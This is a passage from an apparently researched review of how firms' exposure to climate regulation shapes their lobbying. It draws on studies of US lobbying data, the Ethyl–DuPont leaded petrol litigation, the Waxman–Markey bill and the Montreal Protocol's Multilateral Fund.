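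The draft also reports that firms that talked more about opportunities were more likely to lobby the Department of Energy, which funds research, but no more likely to lobby the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes emission rules. Firms that talked more about regulation were more likely to lobby each agency. A firm that lobbies the Department of Energy probably wants money for a project, while one that lobbies the EPA could want a weaker or a stronger rule.

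### Which side do firms take?

General Motors reported spending $3.24 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2020. The bills it listed included a tax credit for electric vehicles and a repeal of fuel-economy standards. The filing doesn't show which of these General Motors supported.

One way around this problem is to use firms' public positions. *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* (Cory, Lerner and Osgood, 2021) identified more than 80 coalitions that had campaigned on climate policy in the United States. They had over 13,000 members between them, and 27 of the coalitions opposed climate action. Most of the firms and associations that opposed it had no business in the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity.

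Low emitters can make up most of the opponents of climate policy without being more likely to oppose it, because there are far more of them. For example, if 40% of 200 heavy emitters and 2% of 10,000 low emitters opposed a carbon tax, the opponents would include 80 heavy emitters and 200 low emitters, even though a heavy emitter was twenty times as likely to oppose the tax.

Cory and colleagues attribute low emitters' opposition to their links with suppliers and customers. A maker of concrete pipes may emit little carbon, but a carbon tax would raise the price of the cement it buys. A silica mine could lose sales if the tax made concrete more expensive. Firms that bought more from heavily emitting industries, or sold more to them, were much more likely to join a coalition against climate action. A firm's own emissions can therefore be a poor guide to how much it stands to lose in absolute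 terms.

Members of this wider coalition also did 66% of American lobbying on climate policy. Some of that lobbying may have been for policies like clean-energy subsidies, which a firm can support while opposing a carbon tax.

Public coalitions show a firm's side but not how much it spent on its own lobbying. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, tried to measure both for US-listed firms from 2001 to 2025. They found climate topics in 28,290 of 288,596 lobbying reports, and divided the spending in each report equally among the issues it listed:

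*climate spending = spending in the report × (climate issues ÷ all issues)*

If a firm spent $100,000 and one of its four issues was climate, they counted $25,000.

Leippold and colleagues used political donations to infer whether each report reflected support or opposition. They treated a firm's climate lobbying as opposition if its executives had given at least 75% of their donations over three years to Republicans, and as support if at least 75% had gone to Democrats. ExxonMobil's executives, for example, have given 97% of their donations to Republicans since 2010, while General Motors' executives have given 78% to Democrats. When executives' donations were inconclusive, the researchers used those of the firm's lobbyists.

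By this method, firms that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 a year for it. Oil and gas companies spent the most against it, about $262 million over the whole period. Utilities came second with $251 million, and also spent the most in favour.

Firms with higher carbon intensity spent more on opposition relative to their assets. An increase of one standard deviation in carbon intensity raised this spending by 42% of the average but did not raise spending on support. An increase of one standard deviation in green patents raised spending on support by 108% of the average, with no clear effect on opposition. These comparisons were between firms in the same industry.

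The method itself could produce part of this pattern. Oil executives may be Republicans because of taxes, religion or where they live, and the method would then classify all their climate lobbying as opposition, even if they asked for a clean-energy subsidy. It also tends to put all of a firm's climate lobbying in a given year on one side, but a utility might support subsidies for wind farms and oppose limits on its coal plants.

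The classification has some independent support. It broadly agreed with InfluenceMap's grades, which are based on companies' public statements and comments to regulators, and with companies' own answers to an investor survey. So donations seem a reasonable guide to the average firm's side, but a poor one to the position of a particular firm or to the sides on a particular bill.

Li and Flammer (2025), in *Climate Risk Exposure and Firms' Climate Strategies*, reached a similar result using InfluenceMap scores, records of firms' positions on bills, and chief executives' donations to measure firms' stances. Among listed American firms from 2002 to 2021, heavier emitters were more likely to lobby against climate legislation and to join coalitions against it. They compared firms within industries and controlled for size, profits and debt. They report that the results did not depend on including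 energy companies.

Their measure of risk gives a lot of weight to the largest emitters. According to ECGI's *How companies respond to climate risks and why it matters*, they multiplied a firm's emissions by the ratio of those emissions to its sector's average. In a sector that averages 5 million tonnes, a firm emitting 10 million would score 10 × 2 = 20, and one emitting 20 million would score 20 × 4 = 80. The score doesn't adjust for the firm's size or value, so it is closer to a measure of absolute stake than of exposure share.

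Carmakers are a useful test because they make similar products and face the same rules. Baehr and colleagues found that Ford and General Motors, which were more exposed to opportunities in electric vehicles, supported policies to promote clean technology and build infrastructure. Toyota faced more regulatory risk and lobbied to slow down emission standards.

However, General Motors and Toyota had similar scores on the earnings-call measure in the 2023 draft:

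| 2020 score | BMW | General Motors | Toyota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 8.72 | 2.93 | 2.34 |
| Regulation | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Overall | 11.8 | 5.44 | 5.58 |

General Motors' and Toyota's products explain their different positions better than these scores, which alone might have led someone to expect similar positions. General Motors was planning 30 electric models, while Toyota still preferred hybrids, which also burn petrol. A strict standard would have helped General Motors sell its new cars and reduced the value of Toyota's lead in hybrids. BMW, with by far the highest score for regulation, was also the furthest ahead in electric cars.

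### What predicts stance, and what predicts intensity?

Baehr and colleagues found that both opportunities and regulatory threats increase lobbying intensity, which makes sense because firms may lobby for gains as well as against losses. Whether a firm supports or opposes a policy should depend on whether the opportunity or the threat is larger. This fits the finding that carbon intensity predicts spending against climate policy, while green patents predict spending in favour.

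Within the utility industry, lobbying on climate policy varied with the kind of assets a company owned. Leippold and colleagues compared utilities by how much electricity they generated from each fuel relative to their total assets. Those with more coal and gas spent more opposing climate policy, and those with more nuclear power spent more supporting it. The effect of coal was small, though. One standard deviation more coal generation increased spending on opposition by 9% of the average. Companies with more renewable energy did not spend more supporting climate policy, which is surprising if companies lobby as much for gains as against losses. Perhaps renewable subsidies already seemed secure, or these companies left the lobbying to trade associations.

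It is harder to tell whether absolute stake or exposure share better predicts how intensely companies lobby. Coal companies lobbied against climate policy in 33% of quarters, compared with 27% for oil and gas companies. In the quarters when they lobbied, coal companies spent about $210,000 and oil and gas companies about $420,000. Coal companies are usually much smaller, so they probably spent more relative to their size, as one would expect if exposure share matters.

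But the loss formula could explain these figures too. Because lobbying has diminishing returns, a firm with ten times as much to lose should spend more, but less than ten times as much. The oil and gas figures are also averages that combine large companies like ExxonMobil with small drilling companies. None of these studies compares firms with the same absolute stake but different exposure shares, which would be a better comparison.

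Firm characteristics other than exposure also predict stance. Li and Flammer found more opposition among firms with short time horizons, and *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) connects opposition to short-term investors.

### How good are the measures?

**Carbon intensity does not measure asset specificity.** A haulage company may emit a lot of carbon for its size, but its lorries are easy to sell. A coal mine may emit less than the power stations that burn its coal, even though its assets are highly specific. Delmas and colleagues included emissions from a firm's suppliers but not those from customers' use of its products, which account for most of a coal company's exposure. Carbon intensity also doesn't reflect how cheaply a firm could cut its emissions. Two cement makers might emit the same amount per tonne, but if one could switch to a cleaner process at little cost,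 it would have much less reason to resist regulation.

**Climate lobbying is becoming harder to identify.** A lobbying report may list only a bill's number without mentioning climate. According to ECGI's review of a 2025 lecture by Sautner, firms increasingly file such reports, and by 2022 a search for climate words would have found only a small fraction of some firms' lobbying against climate policy. Leippold and colleagues therefore also searched for 3,157 climate-related bills, while Delmas and colleagues searched for the names and numbers of only two. If the firms with the most to lose are also the most secretive, a simple keyword search will make exposure look like a weaker predictor of lobbying than it is.

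**Lobbying through trade associations obscures their members' positions.** The US Chamber of Commerce spent more than $60 million in 2008 on lobbying that Delmas and colleagues counted as opposition to climate legislation. American associations must report their lobbying but not how much each member contributed. In one version of their analysis, Leippold and colleagues divided each association's climate spending among its members by revenue, which added about 13% to firms' own spending against climate policy and 4% to their spending in favour. But this method would have assigned part of the Chamber's 2008 opposition to PG&E, which disagreed with the Chamber's position and left over it the following year. Leaving associations out would understate the activity of a company like DuPont, which in the early 1980s opposed CFC rules largely through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

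Exposure isn't randomly assigned, and political influence can lead to exposure as well as result from it. An oil company that expects its lobbying to succeed has more reason to drill new wells, and a firm that expects protection from imports may build factories it would otherwise consider too risky. Delmas and colleagues compared lobbying with the previous year's emissions, since lobbying can't change past emissions. But emissions usually change slowly, and a company may have built a power station years ago because it already trusted its political connections.

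A third factor could also cause both exposure and lobbying. For example, a chief executive who dislikes environmentalists might both invest in coal and fight climate rules. The regressions control for factors such as size and profits, but not for executives' attitudes. Baehr and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would have to be about 20 times as strong as a firm's total lobbying to make the link between regulatory exposure and the decision to lobby statistically insignificant, and more than twice as strong to do the same for the link with lobbying spending. This makes it less likely that a hidden factor explains the whole association with the decision to lobby, but it doesn't rule out reverse causation.

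### Has anyone tested exposure share or stranded assets directly?

None of these studies compares a firm's position on a rule with how much of the firm's value that rule would destroy. This is true for both exposure share and stranded-asset exposure.

| Study | Measure of exposure | Political outcome | How it identifies the firm's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt and colleagues | R&D intensity, job immobility | Contact with Parliament and government | The firm is seeking help |
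| Egerod and Justesen | Fixed assets over total assets | Protection granted | The firm is seeking help |
| Delmas and colleagues | Emissions | Whether it lobbies, and spending | It doesn't |
| Baehr and colleagues | Talk on earnings calls | Whether it lobbies, spending and agencies approached | Only in the car industry |
| Cory and colleagues | Carbon in purchases and sales | Coalition membership | Public position |
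| Leippold and colleagues | Carbon intensity, green patents, fuels | Spending for and against | Donations |
| Li and Flammer | Emissions, weighted by sector | Lobbying and coalition membership | Bill positions, InfluenceMap scores and donations |

The comparison of utilities comes fairly close to answering this question. Climate policy could strand coal plants, and a company's coal generation divided by its assets roughly measures how much of its business is at risk. But the ratio doesn't account for how old the plants are or whether customers would have to pay for closing them early. In many American states, regulators can let a utility recover such costs through its electricity prices, and shareholders might then lose very little.

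Share prices could provide a better measure of exposure. Suppose news about a bill raises its chance of becoming law by 20 percentage points, and a company's shares fall 3% as a result. Investors then seem to expect the law to destroy about 15% of the company's value (3% ÷ 0.2), which is an estimate of its exposure share. The estimate would account for redeployment and any gains from new products, as far as investors can foresee them.

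Leippold and colleagues found that companies that lobbied more against climate policy lost share value around the announcement of the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, and gained it around the failure of the Waxman–Markey climate bill. From 2010 onwards, one standard deviation more of this lobbying was also associated with share returns about 3% a year higher, even after they allowed for emissions. They interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk of stricter policy. If they are right, companies that lobby against climate policy have more to lose from it, and emissions capture only part of that potential loss. But this doesn't show how well a company's potential loss would predict its stance.

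According to Baehr and colleagues, Meng and Rode (2019) found that companies with more at stake in Waxman–Markey lobbied more, whether they stood to gain or lose.

A direct test of stance would need an estimate of what each firm would lose from a particular rule and a record of the firm's position on it. For listed companies, a researcher could estimate the loss from share prices and take the positions from Colorado, where lobbyists' clients must report them. However, a bill in one state may affect too little of a national company's business to move its share price.

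## Why do some exposed firms accept rules while some barely exposed firms fight them?

In 2009 the aluminium company Alcoa lobbied for the Waxman–Markey climate bill. A competitor, Noranda Aluminum, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico if it became law. Energy accounts for about 20% of the cost of producing aluminium, so the bill would have raised costs for both companies. If exposure were all that mattered, both would have opposed the bill.

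### When a rule hurts competitors more

The political scientist Amanda Kennard argued in 2020 that a firm can profit from a costly rule if the rule costs its competitors more. Higher production costs push up the market price. If the price rises by more than the firm's own costs, the firm earns more on each unit and wins customers from its competitors.

In Kennard's model, two firms sell the same good, and each chooses its output taking the other's into account. Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and neither firm has production costs until the rule takes effect.

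| | No rule | Rule adds $4 a unit to A's costs and $20 to B's | Rule adds $12 a unit to A's costs and $20 to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $33.33 | $41.33 | $44.00 |
| A's profit | $1,111 | $1,394 | $1,024 |
| B's profit | $1,111 | $455 | $576 |

The price rises by a third of the combined increase in costs. In the middle column that is a third of $24, or $8, which is twice the increase in A's own costs. In the last column the price rises by $10.67, which doesn't cover A's extra $12. Firm A therefore gains only if the rule raises B's costs by more than twice as much as A's, so at most one of the two firms can gain.

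Foreign competition raises the threshold, because a domestic rule doesn't affect importers' production costs. If one importer also sold in this market, the price would rise by only a quarter of the combined increase in A's and B's costs, and B's costs would have to rise by more than three times as much as A's for A to profit. Aluminium smelters face strong foreign competition, so Alcoa would have needed a large advantage over Noranda to profit from the bill in this way. Alcoa may have had other reasons to support the bill. It was a founding member of the business group whose draft the bill followed, and a company that helps write a rule can avoid the terms that would hurt it most.

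The electricity company Xcel Energy is a clearer example. In 2004 it opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters later approved. Xcel then found that it could meet the standard easily, while competitors with older gas plants struggled. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard. Xcel seems to have learned only by complying with the rule that its stake was different from what it had expected.

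Kennard tested the argument on 8,216 listed American firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter of Waxman–Markey if it disclosed lobbying and backed the bill in public. To estimate how hard the bill would hit a firm's competitors, Kennard calculated the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity and the share in areas with coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation in either share raised the probability of supportive lobbying by about 70%, for example from 1% to 1.7%.

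A firm can't easily choose where its competitors build their factories, so its own lobbying is unlikely to have caused this pattern. But a firm whose competitors are in coal country may itself be in a state where customers and politicians care more about the climate. Kennard controlled for whether the firm's own area had high costs, but that wouldn't fully capture local politics.

Share prices give weaker support. After the House passed the bill, manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority did better. Some of those gains could be due to chance, since share prices move for many reasons over a few days.

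Kennard's argument keeps the idea of an absolute stake but changes how to calculate it. The formula should subtract any profit that a firm would take from its competitors, as well as the gain from selling a replacement. In the middle column of the table, the rule raises A's costs, yet A's absolute stake is minus $283. This may partly explain why Baehr and colleagues found that exposure relative to others in the same industry predicted lobbying.

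The model also suggests that supporters are harder to observe than opponents. When a policymaker has no interest in regulating, firms that would gain from a rule spend almost nothing, but their competitors continue spending to keep it off the agenda. In Kennard's example, an oil industry group lobbied the George W. Bush administration to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and there was no sign of serious pressure from firms on the other side. An industry can therefore look united against a rule even though some of its members would profit from it.

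### Owners who cannot wait

Two firms may also value the same rule differently because one cares more about this year's profits. Suppose a rule requires each firm to spend $100 million now on a cleaner process that will save it $200 million in ten years. A firm that uses a discount rate of 5% a year values that saving at $123 million today, so it gains $23 million from the rule, while a firm that uses 10% values the saving at $77 million and loses $23 million.

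Finnegan and Meckling argue that who owns a firm determines which of these calculations its managers make. Investors in a listed company can sell their shares after one disappointing quarter, and the chief executive may lose a bonus or a job as a result. An owner with a large stake has more reason to find out whether profits fell because of bad management or a sensible investment.

Their study covered energy companies, mines, utilities and energy-intensive manufacturers in the United States from 2012 to 2020. They measured opposition to climate policy by the percentage of each firm's corporate political donations that went to Republicans rather than Democrats. The sample included 744 firms that had donated and 11,881 randomly selected firms that had not. Firms that gave nothing scored zero, so the average score was only 1.19 out of 100.

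Finnegan and Meckling compared listed firms, and firms with a large owner, with groups weighted to match them in size, industry, home state and year. For their other comparisons, they used ordinary regressions with similar controls and included only listed firms.

| Difference between firms | Difference in opposition score |
|---|---|
| Listed on a stock market rather than privately held | +0.9 |
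| One owner holds more than 25% | −1.0 |
| One standard deviation more owned by active fund managers | +1.1 |
| One standard deviation more owned by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street | +0.9 |
| One standard deviation more paid out in dividends and share buybacks | +0.7 |

A difference of 0.9 points is equivalent to nine more firms in every thousand giving all their donations to Republicans. That is a small number of firms, but 0.9 points is large compared with the average score. The effect of having a large owner was more than ten times as strong among listed firms as among private ones, which would be expected if large owners protect managers from the stock market.

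Firms that gave only to Democrats and firms that gave nothing both score zero, so listed firms could score higher because they donate more often, whatever they think of climate policy. Finnegan and Meckling got similar results when they controlled for the total amount donated, and when they replaced the score with membership of coalitions against climate action. Listed firms are therefore probably more opposed to climate policy, but how much more is uncertain.

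Impatience is also only one possible explanation. A firm with few good investments left may return more cash to its shareholders and also have little to gain from adapting to climate policy. Impatience doesn't easily explain the result for BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street either, because they mostly run funds that must hold a company's shares for as long as it stays in an index, so they can't threaten to sell after a bad quarter. But Finnegan and Meckling point to evidence that such funds usually vote with managers on buybacks and mergers, which could have much the same effect as a threat to sell.

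Ownership made little difference among fossil fuel companies. It mattered mainly in other polluting industries, where a firm could expect to survive a strict policy and perhaps benefit later. Even a patient owner has little reason to accept a rule that would close the business. Time horizons therefore seem to matter most for firms with moderate exposure.

### Firms that prepare for a rule while lobbying against it

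Kwon, Lowry and Verardo (2022), in *Environmental lobbying, innovation, and the green transition*, found that many firms with green patents lobby against environmental rules, even though stricter rules should make those patents more valuable. Their data covered listed American firms from 1999 to 2020. In a given year, 18.7% of the lobbying firms with green patents lobbied for environmental protection and 21.2% lobbied against it. These firms also spent nearly four times as much on environmental lobbying as firms that had only other kinds of patent.

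Like Leippold and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues inferred a firm's side from political donations, but they used the donations of the individual lobbyists named in each report. If more than 75% of a lobbyist's donations went to one party, they assigned the lobbyist to that party. They classified a report as "green" if it came mostly from Democratic lobbyists and "brown" if mostly from Republican ones. A firm can therefore be on both sides in the same year, for instance by supporting a battery subsidy and opposing a mercury limit.

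Two checks suggest that the classification is informative, even though some Republican lobbyists no doubt work for environmental protection. Firms that put one standard deviation more of their lobbying into the brown category released about 24% more toxic chemicals the following year, while the number of green patents didn't predict releases. Kwon and colleagues also found that using Republican lobbyists on subjects unrelated to the environment didn't predict releases.

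A better predictor of green lobbying was how much of a firm's existing business was green, which Kwon and colleagues estimated from descriptions in annual reports. One standard deviation more green business was associated with a 72% larger share of lobbying on the green side. The result was similar whether Democrats or Republicans were in power, so firms don't seem to have simply hired whichever lobbyists had friends in government.

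Holding green patents while fighting a strict rule makes sense if the patents serve as insurance. Suppose the rule would reduce the value of a firm's existing plants by $200 million and increase the value of its green patents by $50 million. The firm would still lose $150 million, so it should fight the rule and keep the patents in case the rule passes. DuPont did something similar in 1980, when it published a list of possible substitutes for CFCs while opposing further limits on them.

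Leippold and colleagues found that green patents predicted spending in favour of climate policy. Their finding and this one can both be true, because their study compared firms within the same industry, whereas these percentages are averages across all industries. Oil companies, utilities and chemical makers hold many green patents but also have a lot of polluting equipment to defend. Within the oil industry, the companies with the most green patents could be the most favourable to climate policy and still do plenty of lobbying against it.

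### Oil companies that changed their position but not their business

Colgan, Green and Hale expected companies to change sides when their assets changed, or when the companies expected those assets to change. Two of them tested a similar idea with other colleagues in *Transition, hedge, or resist?* (Green, Hadden and colleagues, 2021), which compared what the major listed oil and gas companies said about climate policy with what they did in business from 2004 to 2019.

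According to a policy brief based on this research, The 2035 Initiative's *Oil companies aren't cleaning up their act fast enough on climate*, the researchers judged companies' political positions from 1,747 investor calls. They judged business behaviour from six kinds of evidence, including emissions, the mix of oil and gas, and low-carbon energy deals. They concentrated on the ten largest investor-owned companies.

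The oil majors' opposition to climate policy softened between 2010 and 2018, but none of them moved away from fossil fuels in those years. The most ambitious, such as Equinor and Shell, hedged by buying into solar power, wind farms and electric vehicles while remaining mainly oil and gas companies. Green and colleagues found that companies' political positions did not necessarily match their business behaviour.

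If the softer positions were sincere, assets alone can't explain them. These companies still owned the same kind of oil fields, whose value still depended on people burning oil. They may have come to expect some climate policy whatever they said, and hoped that a more cooperative tone would give them influence over the details. Most of them also sold gas, which could gain from policies that hurt coal more.

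But the measure was what executives told investors, and it is easy to sound agreeable. InfluenceMap estimated in 2023 that 60% of companies with net-zero or similar targets were using lobbying and other tactics to undermine climate policy, according to Finnegan and Meckling. Some of the change may have been only public relations. A better test would be whether the companies also stopped opposing particular bills, including through their trade associations.

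Assets still help explain the differences between companies, as those with smaller refining businesses made more progress towards cutting carbon. A refinery is a specific asset that may need an expensive conversion, or be worth very little, if demand for petrol collapses. The 2035 Initiative reports that some of the resistance to change came from the departments that ran such assets.

Nationality also mattered, but it didn't determine a company's position. Shell and BP were less opposed to climate policy than Chevron and ExxonMobil, although all four had large oil businesses. Tougher European regulation might be the reason. In the paper, stricter regulation is associated with more progress, but in the policy brief it is associated with resistance. Two other European companies, Eni and Repsol, were exceptions to the general pattern.

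### Leaded petrol: two companies with the same product

A cleaner test of the exposure share would compare a dependent firm with a diversified one that sells the same product and faces the same rule. The case of leaded petrol comes close to this. For decades refiners added lead compounds called antiknocks to petrol, which allowed engines to run more efficiently at higher compression. Ethyl Corporation and DuPont both made these compounds. In the early 1970s the EPA decided to reduce their use because lead is poisonous and ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases.

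Ethyl depended heavily on lead. After a paper company bought it in 1962, the combined business got 60% of its sales from lead antiknocks, according to Reference for Business. Ethyl Corporation (1973) told shareholders that the share was 34% in 1972, or about $215 million of $632 million in sales, and 33% in 1973. It added that lead's share of operating profit was "substantially higher" but gave no number. If lead earned the same margin as Ethyl's other chemicals, it brought in about half of the company's operating profit in 1972.

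Even this may understate what Ethyl stood to lose. It made lead antiknocks and other chemicals in shared plants, often from the same raw materials, and warned that losing the lead business would raise the cost of making the others, an increase that a sales figure would not include.

No figure was found for lead's share of DuPont's business, but it must have been far smaller than Ethyl's, because DuPont's total sales in 1972 were more than $4 billion. If DuPont sold as much lead as Ethyl did, the share would have been about 5%.

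Judge Wilkey's dissent in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* summarised the final rule as requiring refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon by 1979. The average in 1972 was about 2.25 grams. If the share of a firm's business exposed to the rule determined its stance, we might expect Ethyl to fight the rule and DuPont to accept it.

Both went to court. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) lists five petitioners: Ethyl, DuPont, two other chemical companies, PPG and Nalco, and the refiners' trade association. In January 1975 a panel of judges struck down the rule as arbitrary, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court set that decision aside in March and agreed to rehear the case. It upheld the rule a year later, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene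 in June 1976.

DuPont joined the challenge in its own name, though it could have stayed out of the case. If Ethyl had won without its help, DuPont would have gone on selling lead without paying a lawyer or annoying the EPA. As with CFCs, DuPont's need for regulators' goodwill did not stop it from publicly opposing regulation.

The absolute size of DuPont's stake explains its decision more easily. A lawsuit is cheap compared with a business with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. If a case cost $1 million and improved the chance of defeating the rule by five percentage points, it would be worth bringing for any firm with more than $20 million to lose. Ethyl and DuPont probably both had much more than that to lose.

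For the same reason, the case is a poor guide to how hard each company fought. Ethyl hired its own lawyers, while DuPont and PPG shared a firm, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. Lead may have mattered less to DuPont, or DuPont and PPG may have shared lawyers to save money because they were making the same argument. Comparing the three companies' spending on lobbying, research and advertising would show more.

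Ethyl sued while its exposure was falling as a share of sales but rising in dollars. The company had been diversifying for years, buying makers of plastic film, bottles and aluminium products, and in the 1970s it was looking for oil in the North Sea. Petroleum chemicals, nearly all of them lead antiknocks, fell from 42% of its sales in 1968 to 35% in 1973, but their dollar sales rose from $211 million to $244 million.

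Diversification may have made Ethyl calmer about losing the fight over leaded petrol. In a letter to shareholders, it said that record earnings in 1972, when lead sales were flat, showed that lead had become less important to the company. It also accepted that motorists would need some lead-free petrol for cars with catalytic converters. But the same letter denied that lead in petrol was a danger to health and predicted serious damage to the economy if the government cut lead levels.

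Refiners could replace much of the effect of lead by changing how they made petrol, so the two antiknock makers had less hope than CFC makers later did of selling their customers an expensive substitute. DuPont's different behaviour over lead and CFCs therefore fits the view that a firm accepts a rule when it expects to gain from it or lose little. Both products were a small part of DuPont's business, so their share of its sales can't explain the difference.

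### Property owners who stand to lose but don't lobby for climate policy

Exposure can also fail to produce political action. Colgan, Green and Hale expected the owners of coastal homes and other property at risk from climate change to oppose the fossil fuel industry. Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026), in *Housing and the politics of climate adaptation*, looked for this opposition in the Netherlands, where much of the land is below sea level and households have large mortgages. They found no coalition of property owners, banks and insurers demanding faster cuts in emissions.

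One reason is that the expected losses are small compared with the owners' wealth. Owner-occupied Dutch homes were worth €2.14 trillion in 2023, or €1.35 trillion after subtracting mortgages. The study estimates that damage to these homes from flooding, extreme weather and sinking soil could cost €22–55 billion by 2050, or 2–4% of that net wealth. Not all of the damage is due to climate change.

Insurers in the Netherlands generally don't cover the failure of the main sea walls and river dykes. A repeat of the severe floods of 2021 would reduce the typical insurer's capital from 158% to 153% of the legal minimum. Banks are even better protected, since they lose money only if a borrower can't repay.

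About 120,000 households may face much larger losses from severe foundation damage as the soil sinks, and roughly 9,000 of them don't have enough home equity to pay for repairs. These owners have a reason to organise, but cutting emissions is a poor way for them to protect themselves. Dutch emissions have very little effect on global temperature, and cuts may come too late to save the property, as Paterson argued about coastal homes.

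Suppose an owner expects €50,000 of damage. A campaign with a 10% chance of getting the government to pay for all of it would be worth €5,000 to that owner, while a national climate law that reduced the damage by 0.1% would be worth €50.

Owners have behaved much as this calculation suggests. A homeowners' association, institutional investors, housing associations, banks and insurers formed a coalition to ask for public money to repair foundations. A government advisory council had already proposed spending €12 billion on the problem by 2035.

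The coalition's members disagree about other policies. Banks want every home for sale to carry a label showing its climate risks, so that they can price mortgages accurately. The homeowners' association opposes the labels because they could reduce the value of its members' homes long before any damage occurs. Van ’t Klooster and Hochstenbach argue that asset owners act to protect their assets rather than the planet.

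Many of these interests were inferred from balance sheets, and a survey of owners might find other motives. The estimates also assume no major rise in sea level before 2050. If buyers began to doubt that the country could hold back the sea, the losses could be much larger and come much sooner. Even then, owners might ask for higher dykes before they asked for a carbon tax.

### Which exceptions contradict the exposure thesis?

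Most of these cases refine the thesis, since the people in them are still protecting the value of what they own. Alcoa and Xcel show that a firm's stake depends on what a rule does to its competitors. Patient owners give more weight to future gains, and green patents matter little while most of a firm's income comes from polluting equipment. Dutch homeowners defend their property by choosing the policy most likely to save it.

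The thesis can be refined until no case could count against it, because one can always suppose that a firm supporting a rule secretly expected to profit. The refinements are useful only when researchers can measure the relevant quantity without first looking at the firm's position. Kennard did this with the location of competitors, and Finnegan and Meckling did it with ownership records. A company's private expectations about which rules are coming are much harder to measure this way.

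The leaded petrol case contradicts the claim that the share of a firm's sales at risk predicts its resistance. DuPont had perhaps 5% of its sales at risk, yet it joined the same lawsuit as Ethyl, which had a third at risk. The case is consistent with the claim that the absolute amount at risk predicts resistance, although we can't tell from one lawsuit whether Ethyl fought harder by other means.

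The oil majors are a problem for both versions of the thesis, because their positions softened while their assets stayed much the same. This is only weak evidence against the thesis if the change was mostly talk, but if it was real, companies can come to accept a policy while most of their value still depends on the business it threatens.

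## Does changing a firm's exposure change its resistance?

If the prospect of a loss makes a firm oppose a rule, covering part of the loss should weaken its opposition. Governments have tried this by giving polluters free emission permits and paying companies to close factories. But a firm that expects payment has a reason to resist until it gets a good price, and perhaps to build more of what the government wants to close.

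### What lobbying did to the Waxman–Markey bill

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill, roughly 14% of all American lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010 (Meng, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). Lobbying records don't show which companies stood to gain or lose, so Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, worked this out from share prices and a prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass.

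If a contract that pays $1 when the bill becomes law trades at 40 cents, bettors think the bill has about a 40% chance. Meng and Rode compared changes in this price with changes in a firm's share price to estimate how much of the firm's value investors expected the bill to destroy. The betting price moved continually, so they didn't have to rely on one or two big announcements, or guess a firm's side from its statements or its executives' donations.

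The expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, as Gabbatiss (2019) reported in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*. Among the firms that expected to gain, General Electric and PG&E were some of the biggest spenders. The two sides spent comparable sums, but Meng and Rode concluded that the expected losers' spending was more effective.

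Congress considered this bill only once, so nobody could compare what happened with and without lobbying. Meng and Rode interpreted the lobbying spending using a game-theoretic model in which firms try to influence policy for their own benefit. They calculated that lobbying by all the firms reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42% (Fernandez, 2019, *First-of-its-kind study quantifies the effects of political lobbying*). Earlier research had put the social cost of the bill failing at $467 billion, so the 13-percentage-point reduction cost 0.13 × $467 billion, or about $60 billion.

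The 13-point estimate depends on the accuracy of the model and the betting odds. Economic news could also have biased the estimates. If a deeper recession made Congress less likely to pass the bill and also hurt Ford's shares, Ford would appear to lose less from the bill than it actually would have. Meng also mentions other problems the bill faced, including the Democrats' loss of their filibuster-proof majority in the Senate, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party.

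Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that losers might be better at organising collectively, gathering information about a policy's effects, or lobbying on related issues, but they didn't have the data to tell which. Another possibility is that blocking a law is easier than passing one. The bill needed a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate, so its opponents could stop it in either chamber.

### Would better-aimed permits have saved the bill?

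Suppose a company emits 10 million tonnes a year and permits under Waxman–Markey cost $15 a tonne. The company would pay $150 million a year, or $60 million if the government gave it 6 million permits free. With the free permits, it would still save $15 for every tonne it avoided emitting, and the national cap would stay the same. But lobbying that cut the bill's chances of passing by four percentage points would be worth $2.4 million to the company for each year of the scheme, instead of $6 million.

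Meng and Rode used their model to estimate the effect of giving more free permits to companies, particularly those that had lobbied against the Waxman–Markey bill. In the model, this reduced opposition and made the bill more likely to pass. That makes sense if losers lobby more effectively than winners, because a permit given to an opponent then helps the bill more than one given to a supporter. The bill would already have given away most of its permits in the early years, so the question was largely who should get them.

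This is a simulation, and no legislature has tested it. Meng and Rode acknowledge that such payments could be unpopular and have unintended political consequences. For example, if permits went to whoever lobbied hardest against a bill, a company that was indifferent to the bill would have a reason to oppose it. Basing the allocation on expected losses in share value would make it harder to gain permits this way, though a company could still try to persuade investors that the bill would hurt it.

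### Paying for the closure of CFC plants

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries compensate developing countries for the agreed extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting substances. The fund had approved about $4.5 billion by 2025, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

China and India, the largest producers in the developing world, had insisted that rich countries pay. According to *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), an evaluation for the World Bank, they would ratify the treaty only if the fund's first three-year budget was raised from $160 million to $240 million. So payment overcame the resistance of governments, but it is harder to say what the manufacturers would have done without it.

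China's agreement provided $150 million over 11 years to close plants making 45,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances. India's took four years to negotiate. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) gives the successive figures:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| India's first request | $250 million |
| World Bank's estimate of the cost | $179 million |
| India's later request | $101 million |
| Donors' offer | $59 million |
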